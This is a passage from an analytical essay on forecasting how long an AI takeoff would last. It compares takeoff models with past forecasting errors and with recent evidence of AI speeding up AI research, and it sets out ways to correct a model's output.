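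The same distinction matters for takeoff duration. Suppose two obstacles will each take either three or nine years to overcome, with equal probability. If the two times are independent, takeoff lasts 7.5 years on average when it has to wait for both, and 4.5 years when the obstacles block alternative routes and developers need only one route. If a single cause makes both times the same, the average is 6 years in either case.

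Frictions should therefore add up most where many different obstacles must all be removed. For AI to transform a whole economy, hospitals, courts, schools and building sites all have to change, and success in one doesn't make up for failure in another. An AI company looking for better algorithms, however, can try another research direction if one needs scarce data or very long training runs. So the omitted accelerants are more likely to offset the frictions in capability takeoff than in impact takeoff, although a shortage of chips could still slow every research direction.

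### Criticism from both sides

Potlogea and Ho defend GATE on the grounds that critics attack it from opposite directions. Some object that its takeoff is too fast because it ignores bottlenecks, and others that it is too slow because it ignores AI that improves itself, so perhaps the model is about right.

Criticism from both sides shows the direction of the errors but not their size, so the errors may not cancel. If the missing frictions would make a three-year takeoff take four times as long and the missing accelerants would make it 1.5 times as fast, the correct forecast is eight years. Both groups of critics would have found real errors, but the model would still be badly wrong. *GATE* carefully lists its limitations and says which way several of them push the results, but it doesn't estimate how far.

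People disagree so much about takeoff that a model predicting two years and one predicting twenty would probably both draw criticism from both sides. Suppose an accurate model has a 95% chance of drawing such criticism and a badly wrong one has a 90% chance. Seeing the criticism should then raise someone's confidence that the model is accurate from 50% to only about 51%. Critics have called GATE too conservative, for example, even though it makes an implausible forecast of 23% growth in 2027.

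The two groups may be criticising different things. Slow adoption mainly affects what AI does to the economy, while a software intelligence explosion mainly affects what AI is able to do. If both groups are right, GATE could predict economic impact too early and capability gains too late, and averaging the two errors would hide both. The criticisms can offset each other only if they concern the same quantity, and checking whether they do offset would require estimating how much each one changes it.

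The argument better supports Potlogea and Ho's more modest main conclusion, that people are probably overconfident if they put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. Serious omissions on both sides are a good reason to avoid such extremes, because they make a wide range of outcomes plausible. If the missing frictions could make a three-year takeoff up to four times as long, and the missing accelerants could make it up to four times as fast, it might last anywhere from nine months to 12 years. Three years is in the middle of that range on a ratio scale only because the example gives both sides the same strength. Davidson's own adjustment similarly keeps the median close to three years, with a much wider spread around it.

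## How idealised forecasts of past technologies turned out

Past forecasts offer a more direct check on whether a model's omissions cancel out, which a list of the omissions can't show. Forecasters have often ignored frictions, and their predictions can now be compared with what happened. The ratio of actual to predicted cost or time again measures the error. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too optimistic.

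### Reactors and driverless cars

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 nuclear reactors to be running in the United States by 2000. The country had just over 100 in 2000. The forecast did not account for slower growth in electricity demand or rising reactor costs.

*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compares the estimated and actual costs of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Excluding interest, the reactors cost about three times their builders' estimates. The early estimates didn't allow for changing safety rules, which forced builders to redesign plants already under construction. Experience didn't help much, since the average overrun grew from about 110% for reactors begun in 1966–67 to about 280% for those begun in 1974–75.

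Forecasts about self-driving cars missed in a similar way. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's cars had already driven hundreds of thousands of miles, but Brin's forecast left out the rare situations they still couldn't handle and the work of showing that the cars were safe. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast, and only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

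In 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a forecast about impact. He expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. At the end of 2025, more than nine years later, human drivers still provided nearly all of them, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was already above 1.8. Zimmer's forecast required everything Brin's did, plus large numbers of affordable vehicles and permission to run them in many cities.

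### Solar power

Official projections for solar power, by contrast, were too low. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The agency bases its projections on stated government policies, so later subsidies explain part of the error.

Solar costs also fell much faster than expected. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how quickly solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

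The solar models included frictions. Some had a minimum cost for solar power, or a limit on how fast companies could install it. Solar is therefore a poor example of a frictionless forecast that proved too slow. The forecasters made the frictions too strong, and someone adding frictions to a takeoff model could make the same mistake.

Way and colleagues recommend extrapolating the historical relationship between a technology's cost and the total amount produced. In an earlier comparison, published in 2021, Jing Meng, Way and two other researchers tested this method on six energy technologies. They made forecasts as if from various past years, then checked them against costs in 2019. Extrapolating from production or from time gave more accurate forecasts than asking experts, and the forecast ranges contained the true cost much more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost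 all the technologies.

A historical trend already includes the delays that held an industry back, so a forecaster who extrapolates it doesn't have to list them. Davidson's assumptions about chip prices have this advantage, but his estimate of the effective FLOP gap doesn't, because there are no past takeoffs to extrapolate from.

### Large projects and the choice of cases

Bent Flyvbjerg studies the planning of large projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, draws on records of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% finished within both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power and 73% for information technology, but only 1% for solar power. Flyvbjerg thinks solar does better because a solar farm repeats the same small unit thousands of times, so builders learn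 quickly, while each reactor is close to a one-off.

The data give strong reasons to expect complicated projects, including new power stations and chip factories, to run late. They are less informative about research, because AI researchers might halve their schedule through an unexpected discovery, which a tunnelling crew almost never does. Planners also have a motive to promise low costs, because they need their projects approved.

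Three famous technologies can't show the typical forecasting error, because people remember them partly for how wrong the forecasts were. Suppose forecasters predict that each of 100 inventions will take ten years. A quarter take five years, half take ten and a quarter take 20. These forecasts are unbiased when errors are measured as ratios. But a writer who looks only at the late inventions will conclude that technology takes twice as long as predicted, and one who looks only at the early ones will conclude that it takes half as long.

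A list fixed in advance avoids that problem, but it can have its own bias. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright had the list assessed in 2002, fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. These figures are an imperfect measure of optimism, because a list of things due by 2000 can be wrong only by being too early. The assessment doesn't count inventions that arrived by then but that Kahn and Wiener had left out.

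### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it. Todd estimates that things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

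| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
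| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd, who writes about AI, had been more optimistic than most about the two tests but still predicted far too little progress. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a steady exponential path, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

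Scoring the forecasts in October 2026 makes them look a little slower than they were. If a milestone due by December had already arrived, the forecast counted as too slow, but if the milestone would not arrive until 2028, the forecast did not yet count as too fast. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too fast. The scoring date can't explain the largest misses, such as FrontierMath reaching the level Todd expected for 2030 more than three years early.

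*AI 2027* is the most relevant forecast in Todd's review because it came from people who also build takeoff models. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario, so they have taken about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. That range happens to include Davidson's correction of 1.3. The scenario described what its creators considered the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median, so a small delay was to be expected. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario. In September 2026 the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

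Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated how capable it would become. AI's economic effect has therefore been smaller, relative to its capabilities, than their forecasts implied.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can also misjudge how much the AI they already use helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 software developers worked on 246 real tasks, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

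The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks with AI took about 1.6 times as long as the developers had forecast, and nearly twice as long as the experts had.

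Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial at METR, found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. The result is also dated. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included zero.

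The second experiment probably understates the benefit, because it missed some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to attract people who would have to give up AI for half their work.

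Because the experiments were becoming unreliable, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but on three questions about the value of the work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR examined seven people who had repeatedly reported a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

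### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the case in which a takeoff model proved too slow. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and they included unreleased Anthropic models.

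According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

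METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

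The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. This fits METR's central figures, in which AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. The group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though events in general had lagged behind that scenario.

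Other people were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised. Six weeks before METR's report, the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

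A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works this out in steps:

- AI capability depends on both training computation and better algorithms. If training computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
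- Algorithms come from both research labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computation for experiments stays on trend, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR's trial and survey give good reason to distrust such reports.

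### The dispute over its cause

Cotra's second step assumes that computation for experiments stayed on trend, which Tadepalli doubts. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) works out how much this matters, using a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

If computation stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubles the computation for experiments, it needs only twice as much labour. Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for this extra computation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implies much smaller labour gains. Using those, he finds that AI labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12, though he expects the true effect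 to be larger.

Tadepalli shows that the acceleration doesn't require a tenfold gain in labour, but hasn't shown how much computing power Anthropic actually moved to experiments. Separating the effects of AI labour and computing power is also slightly artificial. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for that contribution too. The distinction still matters for forecasting takeoff, because better software can keep adding AI labour on the same chips, while a company that diverts chips from other uses to experiments eventually runs out.

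In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up then, but roughly doubled in pace in late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and the leading models as a group haven't sped up fourfold. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

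If nostalgebraist is right, the AI Futures Model may not have been wrong, because it assigned a low probability to an acceleration *caused by AI*. The next year should help show which explanation is right. If the acceleration was a one-time gain from a new training method, Anthropic would continue to progress steadily at the new pace. If AI is driving the acceleration and its contribution keeps growing, the pace should increase again, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this.

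For now, the surprise is moderate evidence that the model's dates were too late. It is weaker evidence about how long takeoff lasts, because faster progress before the Automated Coder makes takeoff both start and end earlier. Takeoff gets shorter only if the same speed-up continues or grows after takeoff begins.

### From the record to takeoff durations

Forecasts of both capability and impact can be wrong in either direction. Google's forecast about driverless cars was too optimistic about capability, while forecasts of solar installation and AI revenue were too pessimistic about adoption. People can buy solar panels and AI subscriptions in small amounts, without first redesigning a city or a hospital. Reactors and driverless taxis need regulatory approval, and a single accident can set back a whole industry. The record supports longer estimates of impact takeoff for sectors that resemble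 nuclear power or transport, but gives much less support for lengthening the forecasts for every measure of adoption.

Most of these forecasts also give a single date, not an interval, but FrontierMath allows a rough check of one interval. Todd expected the top score on this benchmark to take three to four years to rise from 32% to 97%. It rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. FrontierMath is only one benchmark, and a computer can check its answers, so the result may not hold for all cognitive work. But in this case, the interval was clearly much shorter than an informed forecaster expected.

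The historical record therefore better supports a wide range for the capability duration, and it would be a mistake to apply a standard correction because "technology always takes longer". If a forecast of 2.9 years could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, as the estimates for reactor costs and solar capacity were, takeoff could last from about one to nine years. Davidson's simulations already give a wider range, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5, and past forecasts give no good reason to narrow it.

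## Methods for correcting a model's output

A forecaster who thinks a takeoff model leaves out something important can still correct its output. The quickest way is to change the numbers by hand. Forecasters have also added missing factors to the equations, discarded simulations that don't match later events, multiplied the output by the error of similar forecasts, and combined several models.

### Adjusting the result by judgement

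In a judgemental adjustment, the forecaster lists what the model omits and estimates how much the omissions would change its output. Davidson used this method to lengthen takeoff by about 30%, to account for delays in using AI for AI research, the time people need to change jobs, and laborious work such as gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly to allow for a sudden jump. He made no allowance for developers holding back AI out of caution.

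| Percentile | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The two corrections raised the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th from about 16 to about 67, but they barely moved the median because they nearly cancel there. Lengthening the median of 2.9 years by 30% gives 3.8 years, and the extra short takeoffs bring it back down to about 3. Comparing only the medians therefore makes it look as if Davidson hardly corrected the model.

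Davidson's stated corrections don't fully explain the new figures, though. Lengthening 12.5 years by 30% gives about 16 years, and adding more short takeoffs should pull that down, but his 90th percentile is 20. Rounding may be part of the reason. He also said that his probabilities were still changing a lot. The usual weakness of adjusting by eye is that nobody else can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

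In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project used a more explicit rule to adjust the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model leaves out AI that speeds up chip production, so he capped the takeoff in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen at random. An eight-year takeoff therefore stays at eight years half the time and otherwise becomes five or two years. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that researchers must do one after another.

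Halstead's rule and Davidson's adjustment both allow for frictions and accelerants, but the rule narrows the range of takeoff durations while the adjustment widens it. Halstead's accelerant shortens only the longest takeoffs, and his friction lengthens only the shortest. Davidson's sudden jump makes very short takeoffs more common, and his delays lengthen even the takeoffs that were already long. A forecaster correcting for an omission therefore has to decide which simulations it affects, as well as the direction in which it biases the result.

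### The dispute over intuition

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the timelines model that the AI Futures Project had published with *AI 2027*. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. titotal objected that the model had very little empirical support and depended heavily on choices the forecasters had made by intuition.

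One of those choices concerned the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version of the model, this length takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings AI needs, the total time can't exceed:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within four years, even if it starts with tasks that take a billionth of a second. titotal found no good evidence for the 10% figure, and the original simulations never varied it. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to past scores on a set of AI research tasks, but they used their own judgement to predict when AI would reach the top score.

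Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, strongly supported intuitive adjustments to quantitative models because there are no data on several very important factors. But he agreed that the group should have explained its adjustments better and that so many freely chosen parameters are a reason to distrust the forecast. The group promised to fix the mistakes titotal had found and offered a $500 reward for them.

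A reader who disagrees with one of a model's parameters can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a hand-drawn graph. Another participant in the discussion therefore went too far in saying that forecasters who choose sensitive parameters by feel might as well draw the graph by hand. Modelling can also change the modeller's mind. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast later, to 2028, in large part because of the model. But a model of this kind mostly records its builders' beliefs, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for those beliefs.

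Later events haven't clearly supported either side. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the criticised model with one that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Lifland had already moved the old model's median by hand, from December 2028 to 2030, to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he and his colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also be able to automate coding, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, both the new model and Lifland's adjustment moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

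Readers can check Lifland's adjustment because he gave his own date separately from the model's. If he had built the same hunch into one of the model's parameters, nobody could score it separately.

### Adding frictions to the model

A modeller can instead add an equation for a missing friction to the model, estimate the friction's strength and run the model again. This produces a complete new set of simulations, which include effects that are hard to guess by hand, such as training time slowing fast takeoffs more than slow ones.

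Modellers risk adding frictions until the result looks right. Potlogea and Ho worried about this with GATE, so they left its three extra frictions off by default.

When modellers keep adding corrections until the output looks right, the result can mostly reflect what they expected beforehand, even if every correction is realistic. Suppose two modellers start with the same three-year takeoff. One expects six years and adds frictions that each lengthen takeoff by 30%. The model gives 5.1 years after two frictions and 6.6 after three, which looks about right, so the modeller stops. The other expects a year and a half and adds accelerants that each divide takeoff time by 1.3, stopping after three, when the model gives 1.4 years.

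Modellers can reduce this risk by choosing the factors and their strengths before they see the effect on the result. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to do this when they set their parameters in August, although Lifland had already seen the results of a simpler model. It also helps to have a reason for the friction that is independent of the forecast. Training time meets that standard, because developers have to train a model before most improvements to their training methods become useful.

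### Keeping the simulations that match events

Conditioning uses evidence that arrived after the modellers chose their parameters. Suppose 40 of a model's 1,000 simulations match how much AI was actually speeding up progress by November 2026. The forecaster discards the other 960 and bases the new forecast on those 40.

Lifland and colleagues got their February 2027 median for a Superhuman AI Researcher by keeping only simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. They didn't change the model's equations or parameter ranges. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast became slower.

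A second observation can have this effect because many different paths pass through the same point. In each of these three invented simulations, AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November. The last column shows how long the speedup then takes to reach eightfold if the extra speed keeps growing at the same rate.

| Acceleration in May | Acceleration in November | Growth in the extra speed | Time from 1.7-fold to eightfold |
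|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 7 times | 7 months |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5 times | 11 months |
| 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.3 times | 16 months |

If most of the simulations that match November resemble the top row, requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May removes the steepest paths and makes the forecast slower. This happened in the AI Futures Model.

This method requires an accurate observation, and the 1.7-fold figure depends on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI had caused. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the AI Futures Project itself found much less public evidence for this figure than for the rise in benchmark scores. Tadepalli expects that computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. If so, AI alone sped up progress only about 1.45-fold, and the forecaster should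 have kept a different set of simulations.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very different dates. He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph when AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

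Surprising evidence may also mean that the model itself is wrong. Versions of the August model gave the observed acceleration at most about a 4% chance. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in a model that gave it 4% and 20% confidence in an alternative that gave it 30%. After seeing the acceleration, their confidence in the first model should fall to about 35%. Filtering the model's simulations to keep the few that match doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the model's equations are right. Lifland and colleagues did look for reasons their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusions.

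Filtering also can't add a bottleneck that none of the simulations contain. If a shortage of outside data slows the step from automated AI research to TED-AI, even the simulations that match the evidence so far may show that step happening too fast.

### Multiplying by the error of similar forecasts

To make a reference-class correction, the forecaster finds a set of comparable forecasts, works out the ratio of actual to predicted times, and multiplies the new forecast by that ratio. The method doesn't require examining the model's equations.

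Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did this with their own scenario. By early 2026, its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029:

corrected duration = 1 year / 0.65 = about 1.5 years

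The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, which grouped the predictions into categories. Giving every prediction equal weight instead produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which would make takeoff last 1.2 to 1.3 years. More data later raised the main estimate to 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's calculation assumes that the error will be the same during takeoff as before it. That is doubtful because progress comes mostly from people and chips before takeoff and increasingly from AI during it. They also expected growth in training computation and staff to slow, which would reduce the pace further until help from AI made up for it.

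The choice of measure can reverse the correction, even for a single scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast after about 24 months. If Lifland and colleagues' November estimate is right, this took about 19 months. The ratio of actual to predicted time is then 0.8, so a correction based on this measure shortens the predicted takeoff, while one based on the general grading lengthens it.

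Corrections based on wider reference classes differ even more. A correction based on reactor costs would triple a forecast, while one based on the AI forecasts that Todd reviewed would shorten it, because most of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of AI capability seem the better class for capability takeoff, because they cover the same technology and companies, though few of them predict a duration.

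### Combining several methods

Averaging the results of methods with different weaknesses should cancel some of their errors. In August, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One was based on the length of tasks AI can complete, another on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster then gave the methods different weights.

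In a simplified version of the programming method, for example, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the methods differ only in how they set one quantity, and the same person chose the parameters for all three. Forecasters' dates differed more. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 2030 to 2070.

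In November, Lifland and colleagues used a more varied set of methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered by the November acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
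| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most use data from Anthropic, so if its recent progress was a one-time gain, most of the dates are too early. Several also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if one occurred.

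A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* methods are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *c*, then:

error of the average = error of one method × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *c*)

Averaging six independent methods (*c* = 0) removes about 59% of the error. If *c* is 0.8, averaging them removes only about 9%. A seventh extrapolation from the same company's data would therefore help much less than one good method that uses different evidence.

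### Three corrections to one duration

Applying three of these methods to Davidson's 2.9 years shows how much the choice of method matters. The judgemental adjustment is Davidson's own. The reference-class correction divides every duration by 0.8, the middle of the August range for *AI 2027*, which makes each one 25% longer.

Properly conditioning the Full Takeoff Model on AI already speeding up research in 2026 would mean running it again and keeping only the simulations in which that happens. Davidson's rerun with much lower training requirements is a rough substitute, because human-level AI should be relatively easy to train in most of those simulations.

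| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years | About 15% |
| Judgement | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years | About 25% |
| Conditioning (rough substitute) | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years | About 30% |
| Reference class | 1 year | 3.6 years | 15.6 years | About 10% |

The chances in the last column are estimates interpolated from the published percentiles. They differ by a factor of three, while the corrected medians differ by a factor of about two. The forecaster's choice of method therefore matters a lot to someone who mainly wants to know whether society would have a year to react, even if the medians look similar.

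The choice of reference class matters even more than the choice of method. Using the 0.8 ratio for AI's contribution to progress gives a median of 2.3 years, and using the threefold error in reactor costs gives 8.7 years. For capability takeoff, conditioning has the advantage of using evidence about AI itself, but its estimate of 1.7 years is too short if AI caused much less of the recent acceleration than METR thinks.

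### Counting the same friction twice

Applying several corrections one after another can count the same delay twice. For example, lengthening the 2.9-year forecast by 30% for delays, and then by another 25% because events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, gives 4.7 years. But events probably moved more slowly partly because of the same delays, such as the time needed to gather data and learn to use AI in research.

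Davidson avoided a similar mistake when he redrew inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. He didn't redraw the computation needed to train human-level AI, because its range came from an earlier forecast that already allowed for the fact that such AI didn't seem close. Redrawing it would have counted that evidence twice.

Definitions can also include a friction implicitly, as Davidson's one-year limit on workplace changes does. He already chose a smaller effective FLOP gap because of this limit, so a forecaster who shortens takeoff again because weak AI is hard to fit into existing jobs partly repeats his correction. Only delays the definition doesn't cover justify a further change, such as those at firms that could adopt AI within a year but choose not to.

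Forecasters also need to revisit their adjustments when a model improves. Anyone who was adding a few months by hand for training time should have stopped in August, when the AI Futures Model began to include it. Lifland also reduced his general allowance for unknown errors that month because he trusted the new model more than the old one. Similarly, a forecaster who has already filtered the simulations by Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't then shorten the result because AI has recently progressed faster than expected.

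## How headline takeoff durations are reported and misread

Most people never see a takeoff model's percentiles. They know the model only through one number in a blog post or headline, after at least one writer has shortened the original statement.

### From cognitive tasks to jobs

Davidson's "three years" comes from a conditional estimate. If AI that can readily perform every cognitive task arrives by 2100, he thought there was about an even chance that it would come less than three years after AI that could readily automate 20% of them. He also gave odds for two variations, one that measures how long it takes to automate AI research instead of the general economy, and one that assumes human-level AI is much easier to train.

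| What Davidson timed | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General economy, human-level AI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research, same requirement | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| General economy, human-level AI needs about 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Later in 2023, Scott Alexander summarised the work on his blog. Near the top he wrote that Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%.

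Measuring automation by jobs instead of tasks changes both the start and the end of the interval. If every job consists of ten equal tasks and AI can do two of them, it can do 20% of tasks but can't take over any job. AI that can perform every cognitive task still can't do a plumber's job without a robot body.

Alexander explains that "can" means AI is theoretically smart enough, and that actual automation depends on companies adapting it and supplying machinery. This separates capability from impact, but it is a looser standard than Davidson's "readily automate", which also takes cost, time and chips into account. Weak AI might meet the looser standard years before it met Davidson's, so three years may be too short for the transition Alexander describes. Later, he describes AI going from 20% of the economy to 100% in about three years, which a reader could easily mistake for a forecast of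 how much AI will actually be used.

Dropping the condition about 2100 does little harm. At least a tenth of Davidson's simulations don't reach full automation by then, so including them would lower a 50% chance to 45% or less. Mistaking capability for impact is much more serious, because Davidson expected the change in actual use to take about ten years. Dropping the range hides a one-in-five chance that even the capability takeoff lasts more than a decade. Alexander warns that every number in the model is at best an educated guess, but people who quote a number rarely include a warning from halfway down a long post.

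### The 23% that nobody forecast

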